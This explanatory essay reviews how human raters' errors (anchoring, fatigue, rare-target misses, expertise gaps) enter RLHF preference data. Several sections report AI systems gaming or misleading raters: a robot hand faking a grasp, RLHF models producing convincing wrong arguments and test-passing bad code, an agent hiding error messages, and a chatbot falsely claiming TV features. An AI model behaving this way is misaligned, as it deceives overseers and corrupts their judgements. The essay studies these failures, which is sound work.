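The model's input also omits the item the rater saw just before. If all raters see the items in the same order, an answer that follows a terrible one gets a distorted score, and averaging across raters won't correct it. A model could memorise that score, but it couldn't learn a general pattern from the distortion if the order is unrelated to the content. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each rater, which turns the distortion into independent noise that averages out.

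A score or draft inside the prompt is different. Suppose that each rater's score is 70% her own judgement and 30% a suggested score:

label = 0.7 × judgement + 0.3 × suggestion

Suppose a rater's label moves 30% of the way from the score an answer deserves to a suggested score. An answer that deserves a 5 is then labeled 6.2 if the suggestion is 9 and 3.8 if it is 1. A model that sees the suggestions during training can learn this rule, and it will then make the same errors on new answers when it is shown a suggestion. In an extreme case, Burns and colleagues' student models copied a supervisor's answer when it was in the prompt.

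Deleting the suggestion from the training data solves the problem only if the suggestion was unrelated to the answer, like the number on the wheel. A model computes its suggestion from the answer, so a reward model can still predict the suggestion's effect on the label from the answer's text. For example, if the suggesting model scores long answers 2 points too high, raters carry 0.6 of those points into their labels, and the reward model can learn to score long answers 0.6 points too high.

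A model that follows hints may not have learned to do so from its raters. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews research in which language models shifted their numerical estimates towards an anchor in the prompt. To attribute this shift to the raters, a researcher would have to show that it grew when the model was trained on their labels.

### When the suggesting model is the one in training

Showing a model's suggestions to the people who label its test data inflates its score. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4 with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missing labels and extra ones. The same model scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

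Taking suggestions from a different model reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. In the parsing experiment, labels based on a parser's own output raised its score by about 6 points on average, and labels based on the other parser's output raised it by about 2.5. Some of those 2.5 points may have been deserved, because where both parsers agreed with each other but not with the human-based label, the judge preferred the human-based label only 52–58% of the time.

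If the model is trained on the labels, it learns from whichever of its own errors the raters let through. Suppose it reproduces exactly those errors and then makes suggestions for another round. At the catch rates in *Bias in the Loop*, 18% of its misspelt values would remain after one round and 3% after two, compared with 69% and 48% of its errors about the reporting rules. Reviewing therefore preserves the errors that are hard to check, though it doesn't make them more common. Raters working from scratch would pass on only the errors they make themselves.

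Beck, Lee and colleagues tested such a loop on a small scale by retraining the suggesting model on each student's labels as the student worked. They found no general amplification of bias, but large differences between students. Each model learned from at most 70 new labels, so the result is weak evidence about longer loops.

A developer can't tell from a high acceptance rate whether the model is good or the raters are complacent. One remedy is to hide the suggestion until the rater has committed to an answer, as in *WhoSaidIt*. If the developer keeps both answers, the first can serve as a label that the suggestion hasn't influenced. The developer can also compare the two to measure automation bias as *Stuck on Suggestions* describes, by counting how often raters abandon a correct first judgement for a wrong suggestion. Answering first takes up most of the time that pre-filling is supposed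 to save, though Schroeder and colleagues' workers were no faster with suggestions. A quicker version is to have raters answer first on only a random sample of items, and to use that sample for testing the model.

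## Fatigue and inattention

Raters can also mislabel an item because of their own condition, with nothing on the screen to mislead them. Four patterns matter here:

- Fatigue is a decline in the quality of a rater's work with time on task.
- Satisficing is doing just enough to get the work accepted.
- Drift is a gradual change in a rater's standard, such as how rude a comment has to be before she labels it an attack.
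- The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare.

Any of the four could make a rater flag fewer harmful answers in the afternoon than in the morning. To tell them apart, a developer needs a log of who gave each label and when, with some items whose answers are known:

| Pattern | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Accuracy falls with hours worked and recovers after a break |
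| Satisficing | The rater repeats stock answers, or avoids labels that create extra work, at any hour |
| Drift | The share of each label changes although the mix of items doesn't, mostly because of borderline items |
| Low-prevalence effect | Misses rise and false alarms fall as the thing to be found gets rarer |

In surveys, people learn which replies lead to follow-up questions and avoid them to save work. Beck and colleagues found a weak form of this behavior when raters had to type in corrections.

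Timing alone is weaker evidence of fatigue. To watch for fatigue, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) logged how long raters spent on each of 60 pairs of short stories. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, and one rater, a professional reader, kept a steady pace throughout. She didn't rush the later pairs, but she could still have read them less carefully.

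### Crowd workers who stayed accurate

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million contributions from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Over three to nine months, workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers. The busiest 1% of those describing images each worked an estimated 45 eight-hour days.

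Workers who completed at least 100 tasks were about as accurate at the end as at the start:

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

An item counted as accurate if it matched the majority verdict of other workers. The checkers also became about 25% faster.

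Only about 7% of the workers describing images and 2% of those writing questions satisficed, using generic sentences that would fit almost any picture. An accuracy check would not catch these workers, because their sentences were true.

Workers might have stayed accurate only because their pay depended on it. An experiment with 1,134 workers tested this by requiring them to get either 70% or 96% of the check questions right. Average accuracy was 93–95% in every group, so those with the 70% target did not slack off. The 96% target mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who had that target and could see their score, 200 stopped once it fell below 96%.

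The study provides little evidence about the last hour of a shift because it tracked workers by the share of their own tasks they had completed, and those tasks could be spread over months. A worker who tired every evening and recovered every morning would appear to do equally good work on the first tasks and the last.

### Students who stopped agreeing

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, found a steep decline in agreement. Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Over seven batches, kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60. The study's version of kappa treats all five labels as equally likely by chance, so these values mean that two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% by the end.

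Two of the three students also gave longer runs of identical labels in later batches, which the researchers interpret as labelling on autopilot. But the runs were short. If labels come in random order, the average run length is

1 / (1 − sum of the squared share of each label)

Given the label shares in the finished dataset, the average run length expected by chance is about 1.6. The students' averages rose from 1.4–1.5 during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, from slightly below chance to slightly above it. A batch with more neutral tweets would also lengthen the runs, but it should have done so for all three students.

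Working faster did not explain the decline in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

The best predictor of agreement among the three students was the time between the first and last label on a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when this gap was at most a minute, 0.80 when it was up to a day, and 0.65 when it was longer. By the seventh batch, the average gap was over 20 days. The researchers link the growing gaps to university deadlines and tests.

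The gaps may not have caused the disagreement. Early batches had both short gaps and high agreement, so anything else that changed over those ten weeks could have produced the same pattern. The kappa of 0.98 could also be explained by the students discussing their labels. The labelling tool hid each student's labels from the others, but timestamps can't show whether they talked.

### Why the results differ

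Self-selection probably explains part of the contrast. Crowd workers could leave when they got tired or their scores dropped, and the analysis of long-term accuracy left out anyone with fewer than 100 tasks. The three students stayed through all seven batches.

The students' task also left far more room for drift than the crowd workers' task. A crowd worker might have to check whether "the zebras have stripes" is true of a picture. The students had to decide whether an ironic remark about politics was negative or neutral, and that boundary caused more than three times as many disagreements as any other.

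Finally, the studies measured different things. Kappa falls when raters make more mistakes, but also when careful raters' standards become more different. If all the disagreement came from independent mix-ups between two labels, the students' accuracy would have dropped from about 97% to 80%, but there are no reference answers to show whether it did. Hata and colleagues compared workers with the majority, which would miss a decline that most workers shared. Such a decline is unlikely here, because fresh workers who rechecked 15,000 items six months later reached the same verdict on 99.3% of them.

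### Reading mammograms without a break

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many laboratory studies have reproduced it. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) looked for it in routine work, where 360 experts in the English screening programme had read mammograms from more than a million women.

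Between the start of a session and the 200th woman, the experts sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. They detected cancer at about the same rate throughout, and most of the drop in recalls came from fewer false alarms. In a log of their decisions, however, the change would look like carelessness caused by fatigue.

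The researchers conclude that the experts became more reluctant to recall women, while their ability to recognise cancer did not change. A break partly reversed this drift. Differences between patients can't explain the pattern, because it also appeared when two experts read the same cases in opposite orders.

The researchers' best estimate is that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% with every five women, or about 4% over 100 women, but the data are compatible with no change. A Norwegian study they cite found a 5% fall over 100 cases. The English experts chose when to take breaks, so the result may not hold for raters who have to meet a quota.

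### Missing what is rare

Raters who screen ordinary answers for harm are also searching for something rare, because most of the answers will be harmless. In a 2005 experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which participants missed 12% of cancers in a set of images where cancer was common, and 30% of the same cancers in ordinary clinical work.

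Signal detection theory distinguishes two possible causes. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well people can tell targets from everything else. The decision threshold is how much evidence they want before they report a target. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. If raters catch 93% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 7% of harmless ones, d′ is about 2.95. If they then demand more evidence, d′ stays the same, but they might miss 30% of harmful answers and wrongly flag only 0.8% of harmless ones.

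Among 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, the lower threshold produces 7 misses and 693 false alarms, while the higher one produces 30 misses and about 75 false alarms. The higher threshold therefore produces far fewer errors overall, about 105 instead of 700. The lower threshold is better only if a miss is more than about 27 times as bad as a false alarm, which may be true when the harm is serious.

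*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in d′. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

The shift was also larger when people learned after every item whether they were right. Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment in which people began to call purple dots blue once blue dots became rare. A rater who gets no feedback and sees few harmful answers might similarly start to flag mild ones.

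### From missed cells to trained networks

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) traced the low-prevalence effect from raters to the models trained on their labels. They first analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51% of those images. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting helps only when raters are usually right.

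The researchers then had 290 users of a medical labelling app judge images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. For a third of the images, users saw the correct answer after giving their own. When 20% of these feedback images were also cancerous, the pooled yes-or-no labels missed 28% of cancerous cells. Image networks trained on those labels missed 24% of the cancerous cells in new images.

The 24% alone doesn't prove that the networks learned the raters' bias, because networks make some mistakes even with correct labels. A second comparison is more convincing. When the researchers made half of the feedback images cancerous, without changing the images that needed labels, both the raters and the networks missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms.

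Asking the crowd for probabilities exposed the bias. In one example, cells it considered 29–43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous about 75% of the time. Rescaling the probabilities with the images that had known answers cut the crowd's misses to about 9% and kept false alarms near 3%.

### Lapses, thresholds and shortcuts

Whether a model can learn to miss the same things as raters depends on why the raters missed them. Raters with a higher threshold for flagging harm mainly miss borderline items. They repeatedly let the same mild cases through, so a model can learn that those cases are acceptable. Lapses of attention can happen on any item, and occasional lapses lower the model's confidence that a blatantly harmful answer is harmful, but it still classifies the answer correctly.

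Inattention seems to cause some real misses, but not all. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether their minds had wandered. Mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses. But lapses should also reduce sensitivity, and Caruso and colleagues found no consistent fall in sensitivity across studies. If the raters in the earlier example answered "harmless" without looking a quarter of the time, their d′ would fall from 2.95 to about 2.1.

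Some misses also depend on the target itself. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. On displays with two different kinds of target, they missed a target both times in 17.8% of cases, more often than expected by chance. A model can learn such misses if it can detect what makes the target easy to overlook.

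Tiredness is hidden from the model, but a shortcut that tired raters take may be visible. Suppose that rested raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 50% of the time, and tired raters choose it 70% of the time. If a quarter of the labels come from tired raters, the longer answer wins

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 70% = 55%

of the comparisons. This gives it a Bradley-Terry advantage of 0.20, compared with 0.85 if every rater were tired. The model can't tell which labels came from tired raters, but it can see length, so it learns a weak preference for longer answers and applies it to every new pair. Later training may strengthen that preference.

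Tired raters who guess at random do less damage, because they shrink the better answer's advantage without teaching the model to prefer anything worse.

The 70% in this example is a conjecture. No study seems to have tested whether tired or hurried raters rely more on length or other surface features, and the indirect evidence is weak. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare answers and 4.7 minutes to score them against detailed criteria. About 66% of their above-chance success in the quick comparisons was associated with length. But comparing worked better than scoring by a similar margin whether raters spent more or less time, so there is no sign that haste mattered. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), expert raters checked facts more diligently than crowd workers and had the weakest preference for long answers, but they may simply have known more.

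### Careless votes on public leaderboards

Visitors to Chatbot Arena come to use the models for free and have little reason to vote carefully. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of 55,000 published votes from the site with random ones. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they tracked rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st. With 5%, none moved more than two places.

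The simulation probably overstates the danger to the full leaderboard, which had about two million votes by October 2024. Random votes pull every model's win rate towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between models, but with enough votes the order changes little. The real share of careless votes is unknown.

Careless votes are also hard to identify, because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed students unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, and their agreement, measured by kappa, never exceeded 0.27. To identify careless voters, they suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other users' rankings, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better.

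### The rater-state hypothesis

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply similar reasoning to distress, proposing that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately, offer unconditional validation and postpone practical advice. The strain could come from earlier work labelling violent or abusive material, or from preference tasks that involve self-harm or abuse.

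If a fraction f of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance that they choose the comforting answer by δ, the average chance is

p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the chance without strain. In the tiredness example, f is 0.25 and δ is 0.20. Like any shared bias, this shift doesn't average out. If raters with the same employer are also strained at the same times, their labels carry less information. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are worth about 48 independent raters. The size of the shift stays the same, but it becomes harder to measure.

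Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence that strain has changed any preference labels. The reports of distress they cite come mainly from content moderation. They predict that raters will favor validating answers more as their exposure to disturbing material grows, but only companies with private rater records can check this. They also predict that affected models will use the comforting style mostly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral ones. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and instructions.

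The planned pilot would measure the style in three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, using 200 prompts. It would test only whether the measurements work, because a warm tone can have other causes, including a developer's deliberate choice. To test the cause, researchers could compare raters' choices under neutral and stressful conditions, but this would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

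## Raters who know less than the model

An expertise gap is an error that even a rested, attentive rater can make, because she cannot see or work out something she needs to judge the answer. Suppose an AI agent reads a company's accounts and writes a report on its taxes. The rater may not know tax law (missing knowledge). She may know it but have only ten minutes for a report that takes three hours to check (missing time). Or she may have the knowledge and the time but see only the report, not the accounts (missing observation).

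A developer can find out which of these caused an error by changing one thing at a time: bringing in a tax lawyer, allowing more hours, or handing over the accounts. One of these changes can also make up for the lack of another. For example, a rater who knows no tax law could learn some if given a free month.

### The robot hand

The standard example of missing observation is a robot that was supposed to grasp a ball but only appeared to. The primary source is OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray about the method that Christiano and colleagues used on simulated robots and Atari games. Raters compared video clips of the robot, and it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier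 to judge.

The post covers the episode in a few sentences and an animation. It shows that such errors happen, but doesn't report how often raters fell for the trick. It also shows that a robot can deceive raters without planning to. Raters preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so training made that behaviour more common.

### How well raters check difficult work

Raters make many mistakes even when they have the relevant facts in front of them. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, had crowd workers highlight errors in short texts that language models had written from data on weather, phones and football matches. All the workers had passed a qualifying test. The researchers then re-examined 108 of the highlights and judged 45.3% of them correct:

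| Researchers' verdict | Highlights |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partially correct | 4 |
| Wrong category of error | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Undecidable | 7 |

The 45.3% makes the workers look worse than they were, because some of them found a real problem but put it in the wrong category. If those cases count, 70 of the 108 highlights (65%) marked something at least partly wrong. But checking the highlights can't reveal errors that the workers missed. The researchers also split the checking among themselves, so only one person judged each highlight.

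Crowd workers are probably less reliable on work that needs specialist knowledge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that they can label simple images well but can't reliably judge health advice or analysis of a geopolitical crisis. The paper did test whether an AI model could replace the expert. An off-the-shelf frontier model agreed poorly with the expert consensus, and repeatedly rewriting its instructions didn't close the gap.

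Experts need a lot of time to judge current models. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decision-making, two experts graded each answer from six frontier models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Answers averaged about 7,500 words, and grading all six answers to one question took around five hours. A rater with five minutes per answer could read only about a sixth of it at normal speed. The experts also graded answers by a human expert, without knowing who had written them, and judged that they solved 92.4% of the questions. The models solved fewer, so in at least some fields, raters don't know less than the model.

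An expert may also know too little to judge a question just outside their speciality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts saw where a model had disagreed with them and could keep their own answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. Outside their speciality, they kept their own answer about as often as within it, but were more willing to switch. Switching may have been right, because the model's explanations sometimes clarified a detail, but experts are also less likely to notice a wrong explanation when the topic is just outside their speciality.

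Even experts don't always agree on a single right label. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats their disagreement in subjective evaluation as worth studying, not only as noise to remove. A developer can therefore use experts to catch factual errors, but their labels may not provide a reference answer on questions of judgement.

### How RLHF affected raters' accuracy

These studies measure raters' accuracy on a fixed set of answers. RLHF changes the answers and may make them harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which.

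In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. The 35 raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes with the passage, which would take about 15 minutes to read once at a normal speed. The raters mainly lacked time, since the reference answers came from people who had worked without a time limit.

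In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test inputs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the reference tests, which averaged 34.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest reference tests.

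A false approval is a wrong answer that a rater judges to be right. Wen and colleagues measured false approvals on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

| Task and source of reward | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
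| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

False approvals rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming, while the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first reading setup, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

Raters earned more for correct verdicts and used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, at 558 seconds instead of 540. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain the increase in errors. Error rates rose for 71–90% of raters, depending on the setup, so a few gullible raters didn't cause the result either.

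After RLHF, wrong answers had fewer flaws that raters could catch quickly. Arguments about the passage were more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented or selective. Wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that raters wrote.

As a control, the researchers trained models on the correct answers instead. Accuracy improved and false approvals rose much less, so most of the original increase came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

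### A problem with the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the models had seen much less of each story than the raters had. The training program cut each story to 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story. The language model therefore had little chance of working out the right answer, and the reward depended only on how plausible its argument sounded.

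The critics then repeated the training with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed near chance. Access to the story therefore explains much of the improvement. But they reran only one of the three setups and had no human raters judge the new answers.

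The critics found milder problems in the programming task. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and its limit on answer length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But the critics write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

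In that version, the original researchers reply that shortening inputs is common outside the leading laboratories, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates raters who have no time to check a long source. But a rater with three minutes can still look up a quotation in the story, and a reward model without the story can't. The reading results therefore show what can happen when the reward has almost no connection to the truth, and their size is a poor guide to ordinary RLHF.

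The programming result is better evidence about real raters because the reward imitated how they checked programs. But the researchers wrote that reward themselves, so the result doesn't show that a reward model would have learned the raters' habits from their labels.

### Raters who see only part of the situation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what a model did. They assume that a rater considers what might have happened and judges by the average value of the possibilities. The apparent value of an outcome s is then

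G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

where o is what the rater sees when s happens, B(s′ | o) is the probability she gives to each possible outcome s′ after seeing o, and G(s′) is that outcome's true value to her.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. With invented numbers, suppose that an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 and a failure −5. If the agent hides the error message, a failure is worth −8, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing, and the log is empty. The log would also be empty if the agent had skipped the installation, which is worth 0. The rater, seeing an empty log, gives a probability of p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to a skipped installation:

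| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8p) = 5 − 4p |

The agent that hides its errors gets higher ratings on average whenever p, the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure, is below 0.625. This includes a rater who puts p at 60% and so thinks a hidden failure is more likely than not.

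Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for when a model looks better because raters overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. They also describe overjustification, in which a model does worse work in order to prove that it is working well. Their analogy is a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser explaining last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

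At least one of these problems must occur if the behaviour that looks best isn't the behaviour that is best. The proof uses the identity

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

where all four terms are averages. Moving from the best behaviour to the best-looking behaviour raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the left side grows. Either overestimation must then rise or underestimation must fall. The theorem assumes that the same outcome always looks the same to the rater.

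The proposed remedy is to model what the rater believed. If she took an empty log to mean that the agent had skipped the installation, then she was rating an agent that skipped it. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases with an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF didn't find the best behaviour in any of them, while training that took the beliefs into account found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to guarantee it.

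Ratings are sometimes not enough to infer what a rater values, because some outcomes always look the same to her. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so a developer can't tell from her ratings whether she values the two cases differently. When the ratings do contain enough information, small mistakes in the developer's model of her beliefs cause only small mistakes in the values inferred. But the developer first needs a reasonable model of those beliefs, which is hard to get for real people.

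Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to missing knowledge. A rater may see every line of a mathematical proof and still not know whether it is correct. They describe her score as a sum over features:

score = Σ (how strongly she believes a feature is present × how much she values it)

In the robot hand example, "ball grasped" was actually 0, but the rater believed it was 1. A developer who knew this could treat her high score as praise for grasping, and then reward real grasps. Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to help represent raters' beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

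Raters can also be wrong about what the model will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who assumes perfect driving prefers the cliff road, but a car that learns this preference and drives imperfectly may go over the edge. In a human study, influencing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their preferences.

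### Feedback before the consequences

Raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so they have to predict whether it will turn out well. The advice itself can distort that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers, using a language model to play the customers and supply the feedback. Training on feedback given straight after the conversation made customers more satisfied, but their purchases met their needs less well. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The trained chatbot said that two of the three televisions on offer had it, but none did.

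The researchers' remedy is hindsight simulation, in which the customer decides what to buy, sees a simulated outcome showing whether the product meets her needs, and only then gives feedback. A false promise no longer earns a good rating if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. This works even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, but its errors can still affect training. If the simulation wrongly treated 4K televisions as 8K, for instance, the chatbot could learn to recommend them.

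Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained on one kind of feedback or the other. People rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
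| Benefit of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those wouldn't have noticed that one chatbot was giving much worse advice.

The experiment tested the finished chatbots on people, but all the training feedback came from a language model. Shopping is also a favourable case, because a single fact shows whether the television was the right one. For medical or policy advice, a simulation might have to predict consequences over many years, and raters would struggle to judge the prediction.

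### Are expertise gaps easier for better models to learn?

A reward model can very easily learn the errors raters make because they can't see everything relevant. If it receives the same video as the rater, a hovering hand looks like a grasp to both, so the model scores it highly without having to learn anything about the rater's limits.

Errors caused by raters' gaps in knowledge are harder for a reward model to learn than a preference for length, because it can't detect them from word count. To reproduce these errors on new items, the model has to tell right answers from wrong ones and predict which wrong answers raters will mistake for right ones. A more capable model should be better at both, which suggests that these errors become easier to learn as models improve.

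Suppose that 80% of comparisons concern topics the raters know, where they choose the right answer 95% of the time. The other 20% concern topics where they share a misconception, and there they choose the right answer only 30% of the time. Overall, they are right 82% of the time. The table gives the lowest average penalty that three reward models can reach, using the training formula for preference labels:

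| What the reward model can recognise | Average penalty | Preferred answer where raters share a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the right answer nor the topics raters know | 0.69 | No preference |
| The right answer | 0.47 | The right one |
| The right answer and the topics raters know | 0.28 | The wrong one |

As the reward model in this example becomes more capable, it first gets more accurate and then starts to copy the raters' errors. On topics where raters are misinformed, the third model is a human simulator, which means it predicts what people would call right.

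If raters guessed on unfamiliar topics, the third model would have no preference on those topics, and other features that sway raters, such as confident wording, could determine which answer scores higher.

Some limits on what raters can check follow simple rules. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters' verdicts on a program correlated at 0.59 with whether it passed the two easiest tests, but at only 0.49 with whether it was correct. One rater's verdicts correlated at 0.63 with another's, so passing the two easiest tests predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as a second rater did. A reward model that only reads the code would still have to work out whether the program passes those tests, and a more capable model would probably do this better.

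Larger models copied more errors in the study by Ghiasvand and colleagues and fewer in the one by Burns and colleagues, but neither comparison used labels from real raters. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, a newer model that was given the full stories became more accurate, but the reward model could also see the stories, so it had information that a hurried rater would miss.

The claim is therefore plausible for shared misconceptions and predictable checking habits, but not for guesses. No study seems to have tested it directly. A researcher could have specialists and non-specialists label the same pairs, then train reward models of several sizes on only the non-specialists' labels. If the claim is right, larger models should match the non-specialists' labels more often than smaller models do when the two groups disagree on new questions, specifically on topics that non-specialists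 tend to get wrong.

Errors caused by raters' lack of expertise could become more damaging even if they don't become easier for models to learn. As models take on harder work, the share of answers that raters can't check will grow, so more labels will contain these errors.

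## The Dawid-Skene model and the habits of individual raters

A misconception that every rater shares is hard to detect from labels alone, but one rater's habit is easier to find because her labels differ from other people's in a regular way. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate such habits without knowing the right labels. They were working with patient records, where several doctors may describe the same patient differently. The user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, also applies their model to medical tests, treating each test as a rater.

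### The model

Suppose that several raters label answers as harmless, borderline or harmful. The model describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true label, how often she reports each possible label. Let e_j(c, k) be the probability that rater j reports label k when the true label is c, and let π_c be the share of items whose true label is c. If y_ij is the label that rater j gave to item i, the probability of all the labels on that item is

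P(labels on item i) = Σ_c π_c × Π_j e_j(c, y_ij)

The sum is over the possible true labels, and the product is over the raters who labelled the item. Multiplying these probabilities over all items gives the likelihood, which measures how well a set of confusion matrices fits the data.

Multiplying probabilities across raters is valid only if their errors are independent given the truth. Once the true label is fixed, learning that rater B got the item wrong must not change the chance that rater C did too. Raters who share a bias violate this assumption.

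If the confusion matrices are known, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each true label. Suppose rater A is right 90% of the time, B and C are right 60% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. A says yes, while B and C say no. A's answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely if the truth is yes. Each "no" is only 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 as likely if the truth is yes. The odds for yes are therefore

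9 × (2/3) × (2/3) = 4

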